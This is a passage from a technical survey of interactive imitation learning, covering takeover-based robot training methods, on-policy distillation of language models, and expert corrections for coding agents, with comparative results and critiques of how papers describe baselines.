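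These tests are harder for RLIF than its original setting. Every takeover was an emergency stop, so the learner never saw a recovery. The comparison also implemented RLIF as RIFT's own algorithm with ω set to 0. But the lander's failure to land does not depend on these details, because a takeover penalty does not favour landing over hovering unless the supervisor takes over when the lander hovers.

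### Takeovers by real people

Real supervisors may well take over from a lander that hovers and never lands, which would penalise the hovering. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, people tended to step in when a robot had stopped making progress. But this habit causes RLIF the same problem it causes PVP, since the robot's last action before the takeover may be reasonable and still get the whole penalty.

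Teegavarapu and colleagues also had four people supervise simulated robots on two tasks with six methods. HG-DAgger had some success, but RLIF failed to learn either task within the allotted number of steps, even though it had learned on the real arm in 20 minutes. Task length may be one reason. An attempt at inserting the peg lasted at most 50 steps, while the longer simulated task took about 400, so the penalty had to spread across many more steps.

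People are also inconsistent about when they step in. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, showed two operators 100 videos of robots failing, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would intervene. More than half of the marks differed by over 10 frames, a third of a second, between viewings of the same video. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 100 frames, or over three seconds. The same action can therefore lead to a penalty on one occasion and not on another.

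Their method, GAINS, keeps RLIF's penalty of −1 and adds a reward of +10 for completing the task. It learns a range of possible returns for each action instead of a single expected return. It then samples several actions and carries out the one with the highest average return over the lower part of its range, which favours actions unlikely to cause a takeover.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods in simulation, where people decided when to take over and trained programs supplied the corrections. On a box-arranging task, GAINS succeeded 94% of the time, and RLIF, which here also received the success reward, succeeded 50% of the time. GAINS did worse when it learned only the expected return, so part of its advantage comes from learning the range of returns.

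*Res-HIL* (2026) accounts for late reactions by spreading the penalty over several steps before the takeover, with the largest share on the last one. Over three steps, for example, the penalties could be −1, −0.5 and −0.25. In the ten-step drive, these would fall on steps 6, 5 and 4, where the car was drifting. As with EIL's window, a slower or faster human would put the penalties on the wrong steps. *Res-HIL* penalizes only the first few takeovers in each attempt and also rewards success, so that avoiding takeovers does not become the main goal. *UniIntervene* (2026) also combines a task reward with a penalty for each takeover, but trains a separate module to decide when to intervene.

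Some teams tell their operators not to step in at every mistake. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that the timing of takeovers strongly affected how well robots learned with other reinforcement learning methods, which use a task reward. Under its guidelines, the operator completes the first three to five attempts, then lets the robot explore until time runs out, even after it has gone badly wrong. After five failures in a row, the operator controls the whole next attempt. RLIF could not learn from takeovers like these, because the robot's worst mistakes would all get a reward of 0 and a takeover at the very start of an attempt has no earlier step to penalise.

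## Language models with a stronger model as the expert

When the learner is a language model, the expert is usually a stronger language model. Like the programs that serve as experts for DAgger, it can label any state on request, but it has its own weaknesses, especially when it has to continue from the learner's mistakes.

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus all the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy gives a probability to every possible next token. Here too, papers call the learner the student and the expert the teacher.

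Behaviour cloning here means fine-tuning the student on answers the teacher wrote. Distribution shift still arises. If the student makes an arithmetic slip in the third line of a solution, it must continue from a line unlike anything in the teacher's answers. The usual remedy is to get the teacher's guidance on text the student has written, an approach that Song and Zheng (2026) trace back to DAgger in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*.

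### The student writes and the teacher scores

*Distillation* trains a small model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, treated it as imitation learning with an interactive expert. Each training step of their method, Generalized Knowledge Distillation, has three parts:

1. The student writes answers to a batch of prompts. With a probability that the designer sets, the batch comes from a fixed set of answers instead.
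2. The teacher reads each answer and calculates, at every position, how probable it finds each possible next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities at those positions closer to the teacher's.

When the student writes all the answers, the method is called *on-policy distillation*. It needs no gate because the teacher never takes over. The teacher writes nothing, since a single pass through a finished answer gives the teacher's probabilities at every position.

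Let sₙ be the prompt plus the first n − 1 tokens of an answer, and let p_S and p_T be the student's and the teacher's probabilities. A common choice of loss at position n is the *reverse KL divergence*,

Σ p_S(v | sₙ) log [p_S(v | sₙ) / p_T(v | sₙ)],

where the sum runs over all possible tokens v. It is 0 when the two models agree exactly. The loss for the whole answer is the average over its positions.

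Suppose the student has written "7 × 8 =" and gives "54" a probability of 0.8 and "56" a probability of 0.2, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is 0.8 × log 8 + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. Many implementations use only the token that the student wrote. The penalty is then log 8 = 2.08 for "54" and −1.50 for "56", where a negative penalty counts in the student's favour. Weighted by the student's probabilities, the average penalty is the same 1.36.

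In DAgger, the teacher would supply its own choice, "56", and the loss would be −log 0.2 = 1.61 regardless of which token the student produced. DAgger and on-policy distillation both train on states the student reaches but treat those states as given, so neither gives the student credit for steering toward easier ones. DAgger keeps the data from all earlier rounds, while on-policy distillation normally uses fresh answers.

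DAgger's label identifies the right token, whereas the single-token version of distillation only lowers the probability of "54". This difference matters when the student is far from the teacher. Song and Zheng point out that the correction favours other tokens in proportion to the probability the student already gives them. If the student gives "56" almost no probability, the correction does little to raise it directly. Some methods therefore add the teacher's top choices at such positions.

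None of this requires a task reward. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) uses the negative divergence in place of a reward in ordinary reinforcement learning code, but that number depends on the teacher's probabilities and not on task success, so it is a proxy. The lab calls the signal "unhackable" because low divergence always means behaviour that the teacher assigns high probability to. The student therefore avoids the problems of a badly written reward, but it can still learn the teacher's mistakes.

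The signal can also show where a mistake began, which methods based on takeovers have to estimate. In one of the lab's examples, a student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and overlooks that they melt. The teacher's scores penalise the tokens that start the misleading phrases, but not the wrong final answer, because the preceding text makes it entirely predictable.

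### What it costs

Agarwal and colleagues distilled a teacher with about 3 billion parameters into students with 77 to 800 million. On average, training the students on their own answers produced 2.1 times the improvement of earlier distillation methods on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic. All the students had already been through ordinary fine-tuning, because a teacher can give little useful feedback on incoherent answers.

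Much larger models now train this way. Thinking Machines Lab quotes these results from the Qwen3 technical report for an 8-billion-parameter model. Qwen3 is a family of open models, AIME'24 is a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of science questions.

| Training | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the teacher's answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
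| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Or then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

In its own replication, the lab first fine-tuned a student on 400,000 of a teacher's answers, which brought its score on AIME'24 to 60%. On-policy distillation with about 77,000 prompts then raised the score to 70%. The lab estimates that reaching 70% through further cloning would have taken about 2 million prompts, with 9 times as much computation as distillation if the teacher's answers already existed and 30 times as much if they had to be generated. These estimates extrapolate from a trend line, because the lab did not run the larger cloning experiment.

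In a cleaner comparison, the lab used the same base model for teacher and student. It trained the model by reinforcement learning on mathematics, then distilled the result back into the original base model. The student matched its teacher in 7 to 10 times fewer training steps than reinforcement learning had needed. This reduction applies only to copying a good policy, which reinforcement learning had to find first.

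### Expert corrections for agents

A language model can also act as an *agent* that works through many turns. In each turn it writes reasoning and a command, then receives the result. For an agent that fixes software, the state includes the files it has changed and all the output so far. A mistake can therefore change the environment as well as the text, and every run takes time because the commands have to execute.

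The usual benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The agent must find and fix the fault, and its fix must pass tests it cannot see.

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the student starts each run, and the expert takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30 and finishes the job. The system rewrites the history in the expert's own format, so the earlier work looks like the expert's own. In one run, the student spent 29 turns looking for a bug without finding it. The expert then found the bug, fixed it and tested the fix.

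Only the expert's turns serve as training targets, as in HG-DAgger, but the expert takes over at a random point and never returns control to the student. After the expert's first few turns, the states increasingly depend on the expert's choices. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that DAgger's guarantee no longer holds.

They accept this partly because a finished run can be tested. A DAgger label is never executed, so no test can show whether it would have led to a working repair. Lauffer and colleagues discard every run that fails the tests, so the test result is a form of reward, although training on the remaining runs is pure imitation.

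Some runs that passed the tests contained long loops, such as reading a file piece by piece over dozens of turns. Lauffer and colleagues therefore also removed runs with the same action three times in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands. This filter removed only 3.6% of the runs for their 32-billion-parameter student, but without it the final success rate was 36.4% instead of 40.0%. Training the student on its own turns as well lowered the success rate to 31.8%, barely above the 31.2% before training.

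Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stay closer to the original algorithm. At each turn, either the teacher or the student is chosen at random to act, and the teacher labels every state. The teacher's share of the turns falls from 100% in the first round to 60% in the third, and stays there for the last two rounds. Because the share does not tend to zero, DAgger's guarantee does not apply here either. The teacher keeps a high share because a weak student left alone soon gets stuck, and the teacher then has only hopeless situations to label.

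This method also needs only the teacher's text, so it works with commercial models whose probabilities are not available. It depends less on tests because Li, Qiang and colleagues keep every run that ends with a valid submission, whether or not the repair works. The cloned policy in their comparison learned only from runs that passed the tests.

They also measured distribution shift directly, as the divergence between student and teacher on the student's own runs. With cloning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With the DAgger variant, it stayed near 0.10.

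The most recent of these systems, described in *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026), collects and stores the slow runs before training. The teacher does most of them alone, but in a tenth of them the student takes the first turns, up to a set number. The system drops runs that fail verification. The teacher then reviews each remaining run and picks the 40% of its own turns that mattered most, judging by what happened later. In training, the current student writes a response at one of these turns, and the teacher scores it as in on-policy distillation. The response is never executed, so one stored run can be used for many updates.

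The method therefore uses the task's outcome twice, in the filter and in the teacher's choice of turns. The choice of turns appears to matter. Used alone, it raised success from 53.7% to 57.3%, while a random 40% of the turns gave no improvement.

The table shows success rates on SWE-bench Verified. The last two columns concern the runs with expert corrections.

| Study and student | Before | Cloning | On-policy distillation | With corrections | Runs kept |
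|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lauffer and colleagues, 32B | 31.2% | 36.0% | not tested | 40.0% | those that pass the tests |
| Li, Qiang and colleagues, 4B | 11.2% | 22.9% | 23.4% | 27.3% | valid submissions |
| Li, Qiang and colleagues, 8B | 7.7% | 23.4% | 26.2% | 29.8% | valid submissions |
| Hou and colleagues, 9B | 53.2% | 54.7% | 57.7% | 59.5% | those that pass verification |

The rows are not comparable because the models and settings differ. Within each row, corrections beat the best alternative by about 2 to 4 points. For Lauffer and colleagues, that lead is 20 problems. Their best result came from mixing 961 corrected runs with 2,000 ordinary demonstrations, and the alternative was 3,000 demonstrations alone. Only Hou and colleagues report a spread over several training runs, and their lead is much larger than that spread. Their method also took 3.0 hours, compared with 7.5 for the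 table's version of on-policy distillation.

*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) argues against DAgger's practice of having the teacher label every turn, because many actions can be judged only later and the teacher also makes mistakes. Instead, the teacher reads the whole run before deciding where the student went wrong. It corrects that step, and the student continues from there.

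### A stronger teacher may have nothing to teach

On-policy distillation pulls the student toward the teacher even where the student is better. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* with a small model that reinforcement learning had improved at mathematics. When they used the model's earlier version as its teacher, the model lost almost exactly what it had gained.

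They then repeated the experiment with a teacher nearly five times as large, which scored slightly higher than the student, but the student fell back to the same level. The large teacher came from the same family as the student's earlier version, and the two apparently gave high probability to much the same tokens on the student's text. A better test score therefore doesn't guarantee better guidance at any given token.

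In a related test, the earlier version was the student. When taught by the small model that had been through reinforcement learning, it closed more than 80% of the gap to that teacher. It learned nothing from the large teacher, even though the two teachers were about equally good. Li, Zuo and colleagues conclude that a teacher must know something the student's training did not already cover and reason in a style similar enough to the student's. Where the styles differ, fine-tuning the student on the teacher's answers first helps considerably.

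The loss does not encourage the student to surpass its teacher. Agarwal and colleagues offer an optional task-reward term for this purpose.

### Continuing from someone else's mistakes

DAgger's bound depends on an expert who can recover from the learner's errors, and language models are often worse at this than at solving the problem from the start. Li, Zuo and colleagues cut off long student solutions at various points and let the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's after 1,000 tokens of the student's work, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. Training on very long answers became unstable, starting with the last tokens. Answers of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens worked best.

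Some of this decline is unavoidable, since a late takeover leaves less room to change the result. But Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* that a teacher can learn to avoid part of it. They tested three versions of a 4-billion-parameter teacher on eight mathematics benchmarks, having each version solve problems from scratch and continue unfinished student solutions.

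| Teacher | From scratch | From the student's work |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.8% | 53.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on whole problems | 61.6% | 54.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on student openings | 60.2% | 56.7% |

Ordinary training made the teacher better at solving problems but hardly any better at rescuing attempts that had gone wrong. The third version of the teacher was worse at solving problems than the second but better at teaching. With plain on-policy distillation, its student reached 41.3%, compared with 39.4% for the second version's student. The remedy does use a reward, because the teacher trains on whether its final answers are correct.

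Agents have the same difficulty. Hou and colleagues measured the teacher's confidence in its next tokens after it took over from the student. Its average confidence was below 90% in 35% of its first three turns, compared with 26% of all its turns after the switch. They therefore skip the updates on which the teacher is least confident, although a confident teacher can still be wrong. *Dense Is Not Enough* (2026) compared about 3,000 pairs of continuations, with and without the teacher's guidance, for each of two students. Guidance helped on average but made some continuations worse.

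### When there is no stronger model

The strongest model has no better model to learn from, but a copy of it can act as the expert if someone provides the copy with extra information. Song and Zheng describe methods in which the copy receives a worked solution, a demonstration or feedback on an earlier attempt, and its predictions then guide the student, which receives none of these. Robot teachers with access to a simulator's full state work on the same principle.

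An older version of a model can also serve as the expert, but only to restore abilities that the newer version has lost. When Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned a model on company documents, the model's score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. Distilling from the version before the fine-tuning raised the score to 83% without losing the new knowledge.

The expert can also be a person. People already correct agents while the agents work, and *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-AI Interaction* (2026) lists the ways they can do it: sending a message, editing the agent's files or plan, marking whether a result passes, or changing the notes in its memory. These corrections are harder to learn from than a turn of the steering wheel. A message such as "use the other data set" tells the agent what to do, but it isn't an action the agent could copy.

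*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) uses human interventions to locate the faulty computation inside a model, rather than adding the corrections to the fine-tuning data as further demonstrations, as it says some teams do. Its example is an agent that asks a person something the context already answers. The models it studied did this on 82% to 93% of unambiguous requests. In four of five model families, the model asked even though its internal state correctly represented the request as clear, so training it to copy the person's answer would not address the fault.

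Other researchers have used human interventions to train a gate. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) tested whether models can predict when a person will step in while an agent uses websites. GPT-4o had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.85 on steps where people left the agent alone, but only 0.20 on steps where they intervened. On a separate measure that penalises bad timing, a 27-billion-parameter open model fine-tuned on real interventions scored 0.303, compared with 0.293 for Claude 4 Sonnet without that training and 0.151 for a rule that always predicted an intervention.

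## What is demanded of the expert

A teacher model can score a student's text at every position, but people get tired, react late and sometimes contradict themselves. How much this matters depends on what the method requires them to do.

| Demand on the expert | Methods that depend on it | Methods that ask less |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations before training | HG-DAgger, ThriftyDAgger, TubeDAgger | PVP, AIM |
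| A label for any state | DAgger, EnsembleDAgger, on-policy distillation | HG-DAgger, PVP, RLIF |
| Skill at recovery | HG-DAgger, IWR, Sirius, PVP | RLIF |
| Fast reactions | HG-DAgger, EIL, PVP, RLIF | DAgger with labels added after the run |
| Constant attention | All human-gated methods | ThriftyDAgger, AIM, Reward-DAgger |
| Consistent actions | All methods that clone the expert | RLIF |
| Consistent timing | EIL, PVP, RLIF | Robot-gated methods |

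The methods differ most in how many demonstrations they need at the start. The students who trained PVP had no earlier recordings, and Peng and colleagues advised them to keep control for the first episode or two. At the other extreme, TubeDAgger needs hundreds of expert runs to compute its reach-tube. Lemmel and colleagues sample starting states around a central one and have the expert complete a run from each, in batches of 512. If one batch doesn't give the required confidence, the expert has to supply another. A trained network can easily supply this many runs, but few people would.

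People find it hard to label arbitrary states, and such labels are not always much better than demonstrations. Laskey and colleagues compared demonstrations with DAgger's labels in 100 simulated grid worlds, where the expert was a program that always supplied the best action. The labels gave a clear advantage when the learner was a linear model too simple to represent the expert's policy. The advantage almost disappeared when the learner used deep decision trees, which could represent that policy.

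The expert's skill at recovery is often an unstated assumption, but Peng and colleagues list it among PVP's limitations. PVP does not apply to tasks people cannot demonstrate, and it assumes that the person always shows the desired action and stays attentive throughout training. Cai and colleagues likewise assume that AIM's expert behaves correctly. RLIF can tolerate poor corrections if their timing is informative.

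### Takeovers that come late

A late takeover teaches the learner how to recover from a problem, but not how to avoid it. If the human in the ten-step drive had taken over at step 5, HG-DAgger would have recorded a demonstration of how to correct a slight drift. Because the human waited until step 7, it recorded only how to get back from the edge of the road.

Zhu, Meger and Dudek measured the effect of delay in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, from October 2026. They trained HG-DAgger to control a simulated humanoid robot, using three data sets of equal size that differed only in how late the expert stepped in. The policy scored 4,165 with prompt takeovers, 3,714 with average ones and 3,343 with late ones. The termination rate roughly tripled from prompt to late takeovers. The lack of early corrections outweighed any benefit from the more varied states that late takeovers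 might have shown the learner.

The expert in this test was a program, because a humanoid is too hard for a person to steer. The program added up the learner's errors over a window of recent steps and took over when the total passed a threshold. A high threshold represented a distracted supervisor. The experiment therefore shows the effect of tolerating errors for longer, which may differ somewhat from the effect of reacting slowly.

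People also supervised cars in a simple driving simulator, where Zhu and colleagues saw several kinds of delay. Sometimes the expert did not react in time, and sometimes the expert noticed a mistake but waited to see whether the car would recover. Some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash.

Their method, LfDI (Learning from Delayed Interventions), asks the expert to rate each takeover on a four-level scale:

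1. The learner has made a minor mistake, such as slowing down slightly.
2. The learner has made a serious mistake. It will crash within ten steps without help, has slowed down a lot, or has missed a clear chance to complete the task.
3. The run will end unless the expert acts immediately.
4. The car has already crashed, or the expert can no longer prevent it.

The levels are coarse because people are poor at estimating exact delays. The expert can also give the ratings after all the driving is over.

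LfDI uses the ratings to train a cost function c(s, a), which should be high for actions that lead to takeovers. It compares two stretches of driving of equal length, one that ended in a takeover at level αᵢ and one watched at level αⱼ without a takeover. If αᵢ is at least αⱼ, the first stretch must have been worse. For example, an expert who waits until level 3 to step in has seen more accumulated error than one who would have stepped in at level 2 but saw no need to. If αᵢ is lower than αⱼ, as with a takeover at level 1 and an uninterrupted stretch at level 3, either stretch could be worse, so LfDI does not rank them.

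Let Cᵢ and Cⱼ be the costs of the two stretches, each added up over all its steps. The model's probability that the first is worse is

exp(Cᵢ) / [exp(Cᵢ) + exp(Cⱼ)],

and the loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. With costs of 2 and 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss 0.31. If the costs were the wrong way round, the loss would be 1.31.

This comparison avoids EIL's problem of choosing which steps before a takeover to mark as bad. It marks only the stretch as a whole as worse, so training has to determine which steps were responsible. Staying in lane, as in steps 1 to 3 of the drive, also occurs in many stretches without a takeover, so training should keep its cost low and attribute most of the difference to the drift.

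The comparisons alone don't constrain the cost function enough, so LfDI also adds random noise to the expert's actions and trains the cost of each altered action to equal the size of the noise. It then trains the policy to copy the expert wherever the expert drove, and to choose low-cost actions in every recorded state, including those where the learner drove.

On a four-lane highway with human experts, LfDI's policy travelled an average of 928 units and crashed or left the road in 34% of runs. HG-DAgger's policy averaged 510 units and crashed or left the road in 85% of runs. EIL's policy averaged only 130 units and did so in every run. EIL treats driving as good unless a takeover soon follows, so when experts take over late, it counts many mistakes as good driving. Its policy was also the fastest tested.

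This comparison favours LfDI in two ways. The researchers told the experts to tolerate larger mistakes as training went on, so some of the delay was deliberate. LfDI also learned from extra runs that nobody supervised. It still travelled 833 units without those runs, and 706 when the instructed level replaced the expert's own rating. Its advantage on the highway is therefore fairly robust, but it was smaller elsewhere. At a roundabout, LfDI completed 72% of runs and HG-DAgger 61%. At an intersection, both completed about half, although LfDI crashed somewhat less often.

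On the humanoid, LfDI scored 3,863 with late takeovers, recovering about 60% of what HG-DAgger lost through the delay. HG-DAgger with an expert who took over promptly therefore still scored higher than LfDI with a late one.

### What the work costs a person

Most papers measure human effort by counting the steps under human control. PVP's user study suggests that this count is a poor measure of how tiring the work is. Five students with driving licences practised until each had completed at least ten successful episodes, then trained cars with four methods in random order. They rated each method from 1 to 5, with higher scores always better. *Compliance* is how well the car did what the person intended. The second column gives the share of steps under human control in the MetaDrive simulator with a keyboard.

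| Method | Human's share of steps | Compliance | Performance | Freedom from stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 76% | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| IWR | 79% | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| HACO | 48% | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| PVP | 37% | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 |

IWR's participants drove more than twice as much as PVP's but felt about equally relaxed. HACO required less driving than IWR but was the most stressful. Peng and colleagues attribute stress mainly to jittery steering and unexpected behaviour that calls for an instant reaction. HACO's policy, unlike PVP's, chooses its actions partly at random. Only five people rated the methods, so small differences in the table mean little, but the gap in stress between HACO and IWR is large.

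Fatigue also limits how long people can do this work. Peng and colleagues kept each experiment under an hour and gave participants at least three hours of rest afterwards.

Switching control also takes effort from the expert, though published counts of switches rarely measure it. Lemmel and colleagues, for example, counted switches between a learner and a trained network, which does not need time to reorient itself as a human expert would.

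Better controls can make it easier for a person to switch control between the policy and themselves. *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface for a mobile robot with two arms. The operator holds a pair of small motorised arms that follow the policy's movements, so the operator's hands are already in the right position when a takeover begins. Touching a grip gives the operator control of the robot's arms, torso and wheels together. After the operator lets go, there is a short delay before control returns to the policy, so that a brief loss of contact doesn't hand it back by accident.

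Over four rounds of HG-DAgger with this interface, the time operators spent in control per episode fell by an average of 72% across eight tasks, but they still had to watch every episode.

### One demonstration and an assistant

While robot-gated methods spare people from watching the robot, *Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, March 2026) tries to spare them from operating it. A person demonstrates the task once, and a program produces most of the remaining data.

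The program, called the *assistant expert*, adapts that one recording. It finds the target object in the camera image, calculates how the object has moved and turned since the demonstration, and shifts the recorded movement to match. Once per task, the person also has to divide the recording into stages and mark the parts close to the object, where precision matters.

Training then has two phases:

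1. The assistant performs nine more demonstrations while the person watches, and the learner trains on all ten.
2. In four rounds of five runs each, the learner and the assistant share control. A weighted coin decides who carries out each block of eight actions, as in DAgger but with longer turns. The assistant's chance of being chosen falls from 70% in the first round to 24% in the fourth. Close to the object, the assistant always acts.

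In both phases the person takes over only when the task is about to fail. The learner's own actions never serve as training targets.

Ten people tested Easy-IIL on two simulated tasks, and five of them also used it on two tasks with a real robot arm. It reduced the share of actions people had to perform by a factor of nine to ten compared with HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius, and its success rates were within 4 percentage points of theirs on average. On a standard 0-to-100 workload questionnaire, Easy-IIL scored between 25 and 38 depending on the task, while the best of the three earlier methods scored between 57 and 82.

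Easy-IIL still requires people to watch the robot, which the reduction in human actions doesn't reflect. But the questionnaire covers the whole session, so its lower scores suggest that people find watching the robot less demanding than operating it.

The learner can also end up better than its assistant. On a task of putting a basketball through a hoop, the assistant succeeded 92% of the time, while the learner reached 90% after 30 recorded runs and 98% after 80. A large pretrained robot model would have made a poor assistant, since it succeeded only 22% of the time after training on one demonstration and 59% after five.

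Easy-IIL suits tasks in which a movement still works after the program shifts it to a new position. It would be of little use in traffic, where the right action depends on what other drivers do.

### The same baseline with different experts

Papers often compare a new method with HG-DAgger, but HG-DAgger's score can depend heavily on who the expert is. In MetaDrive, it succeeded 4.5% of the time in the PVP study and 61% in the AIM study, which used far less data, though the setups also differ in many other ways.

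| | Peng and colleagues (PVP) | Cai and colleagues (AIM) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | A person with a keyboard | A trained network |
| Expert's own success | 97% | 84% |
| Decision to take over | The person's judgement | A limit on the gap between the two actions |
| Expert steps | 39,000 | 900 |
| All training steps | 51,000 | 2,000 |
| Training runs | Apparently one | Five |
| Behaviour cloning in the same study | 7%, from 30,000 steps | 33%, from 2,000 steps |
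| HG-DAgger | 4.5% | 61% |

Cai and colleagues state their takeover rule only for the warm-up runs, but presumably also used it for HG-DAgger. The training code may also differ. Peng and colleagues took several of their MetaDrive baselines from the published code for HACO, and neither paper lists its settings for HG-DAgger. Both studies trained on 50 maps, tested on another 50, and reported the best checkpoints.

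The network did not drive better than the people, and its learner did not have more data, which rules out two explanations. The difference in gates cannot be the whole explanation either, because behaviour cloning has no gate and shows a similar pattern.

One likely cause is that a network is easier to copy than a person. A network expert drives by a fixed rule that another network can probably represent, which is close to the realizability assumption in the theory of cloning. A person may pass the same obstacle on different sides on different days, and sees the road on a screen while the learner receives a list of sensor readings. Differences in the training code or bad luck in a single run could also explain part of the gap. Separating these causes would require training HG-DAgger in the same code with both kinds of expert, which neither study did.

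The expert's control device also matters. When Peng and colleagues trained HACO with people in MetaDrive, it succeeded 36% of the time with a steering wheel, 14% with a keyboard and never with a gamepad. They explain that people tend to push a gamepad's stick all the way, and that HACO handles such extreme actions poorly. Each result also appears to come from a single run.

The choice of expert may change how methods compare. PVP led HG-DAgger by 81 percentage points with human experts but by only 1 point with the network, although with the network PVP used fewer than half as many expert steps as HG-DAgger. A lead measured with one kind of expert is therefore weak evidence of a similar lead with the other.

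HG-DAgger did much better than 4.5% in other tests with people. In the same PVP study, it succeeded 47% of the time in CARLA, with a steering wheel and 6,800 human steps. With Ai and colleagues' interface, it reached at least 90% success on all eight tasks after four rounds. The policies there had already learned from demonstrations, and adding 100 runs with corrections raised success by an average of 68 percentage points, compared with 33 for 100 more demonstrations. HG-DAgger also outperformed Sirius on the two simulated tasks, the opposite of the result in the Sirius paper.

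Even in those two tasks, HG-DAgger's expert was only partly human. A person decided when to take over and when to let go, but a motion-planning program carried out the corrections, without a human's unsteadiness.

Cai and colleagues used a network because trials with people are slow and their results vary widely. They acknowledge that AIM has not been tested with real people.

### Baselines described wrongly

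Some papers also misdescribe what earlier methods ask of the expert. Lemmel and colleagues write that HG-DAgger uses "human gaze data" to find critical states. Kelly and colleagues, who introduced HG-DAgger, recorded the expert's actions and the learner's doubt, but not where the expert was looking. "Gaze" may be a misreading of "gated". Lemmel and colleagues did not test HG-DAgger, so the mistake does not affect their results.

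A more common error is to describe HG-DAgger as detecting problems automatically. Zhang and colleagues list it among methods that automatically determine when a person should step in. Cai and colleagues make the same mistake in their introduction, where they say HG-DAgger triggers a request for help when uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold. They later classify it correctly as human-gated, as do Gao and colleagues.

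Cai and colleagues also write that RLIF and CEILing, another human-gated method, both require people to assign weights or preference signals by hand in addition to their corrections. This is wrong for RLIF, Luo and colleagues' method, which sets rewards automatically from the timing of takeovers.

The description fits CEILing better. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021), which introduced CEILing, reports the best performance when the teacher both corrects the robot and evaluates its behaviour. But Cai and colleagues cite a 2019 article on learning from corrective feedback for the method.

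DAgger's performance bound does not carry over unchanged to HG-DAgger, in which the human chooses when to intervene. Spencer and colleagues show this with a counterexample that has two forks, so Luo and colleagues are wrong to write that the bound stays the same.

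## Where a task reward still enters

PVP, AIM and RLIF are reward-free only in the sense that their policy updates use no task reward. A task signal can still enter an experiment in other ways, so there are five places to check.

| Where it enters | Example | What the signal does |
|---|---|---|
| Policy update | Q-OIL | A reward for success raises the value of actions that lead to it |
| Gate | ThriftyDAgger | A completion signal trains the estimate of risk |
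| Simulated expert | AIM | A reward and a safety cost train the network that acts as the expert |
| Checkpoints and settings | PVP, AIM | The success rate decides which version of the policy counts |
| Final evaluation | Nearly all methods | The success rate or the return ranks the methods |

The final evaluation is the least troubling of these. Someone has to measure whether the car arrives, but doing so does not change the policy. The other four can affect which policy is learned. For instance, a gate determines where the policy gets corrections, whether it uses a completion signal or a pretrained model of progress, as Reward-DAgger does. Filters on the training data, such as the software tests that Lauffer and colleagues used, belong with the policy update because they determine what the policy copies.

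### Experts that learned from a reward

The network that served as AIM's expert trained for 20 million steps with PPO-Lagrangian, a reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises a reward while trying to keep a separate safety cost below a limit. According to Peng and colleagues, MetaDrive's standard reward gives one point per metre of progress, up to 0.1 points per step for speed and 10 points for arriving. It subtracts 5 points for leaving the road and also penalises collisions, which the safety cost counts separately. AIM's learner later took one step for every 2,600 its expert had taken.

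AIM itself still uses no reward. Its learner receives only states and the expert's actions, so a person who knew nothing about the reward could replace the expert network without any change to the algorithm.

The experiment doesn't show how well AIM works when nobody has a usable reward, the situation that motivates it. A designer who had the reward used to train the expert could deploy the expert, which drove slightly better than AIM's policy. That reward is also closely related to the score used to rank the methods. A human driver might slow down for comfort or leave other cars extra room, and the success rate doesn't measure either.

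In RLIF's simulations, a task signal influenced both how the experts acted and when they took over. Luo and colleagues explain in their appendix that they trained the experts with behaviour cloning or one of three reinforcement learning algorithms, depending on the task. They varied the experts' quality by changing the data. A separate reference value function, Q_ref, timed the takeovers. The expert took over with a probability of 95% if

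0.97 × Q_ref(s, expert's action) > Q_ref(s, learner's action),

and with a probability of 5% otherwise. If the expert's action is worth 100, a learner's action worth 96 will probably cause a takeover, while one worth 98 probably won't.

The appendix states that the weakest version of Q_ref came from data generated by a 10% expert, but it does not specify which reward the values were based on. A value function has to predict some reward, and here it was presumably the benchmark's own. RLIF's learner never received that reward, but each simulated takeover gave it noisy information about which of two actions would bring a higher return.

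Like AIM, RLIF is still reward-free because its update does not depend on the source of the takeovers. The simulations show what the method can do if takeovers reflect the true task well, but not whether people's takeovers do. The tests on a real robot arm are better evidence on that point because a person decided when to intervene, but they covered only two short tasks.

Human experts can also pass on a task signal. Peng and colleagues told participants in the PVP study what the goal was and how the success rate and route completion would be calculated, although the learner had no access to these measures. Experts have to know the task, but this means the study tests whether people can convey a goal that someone has explained to them, which may be easier than conveying preferences that nobody has written down.

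### Choosing a checkpoint without a score

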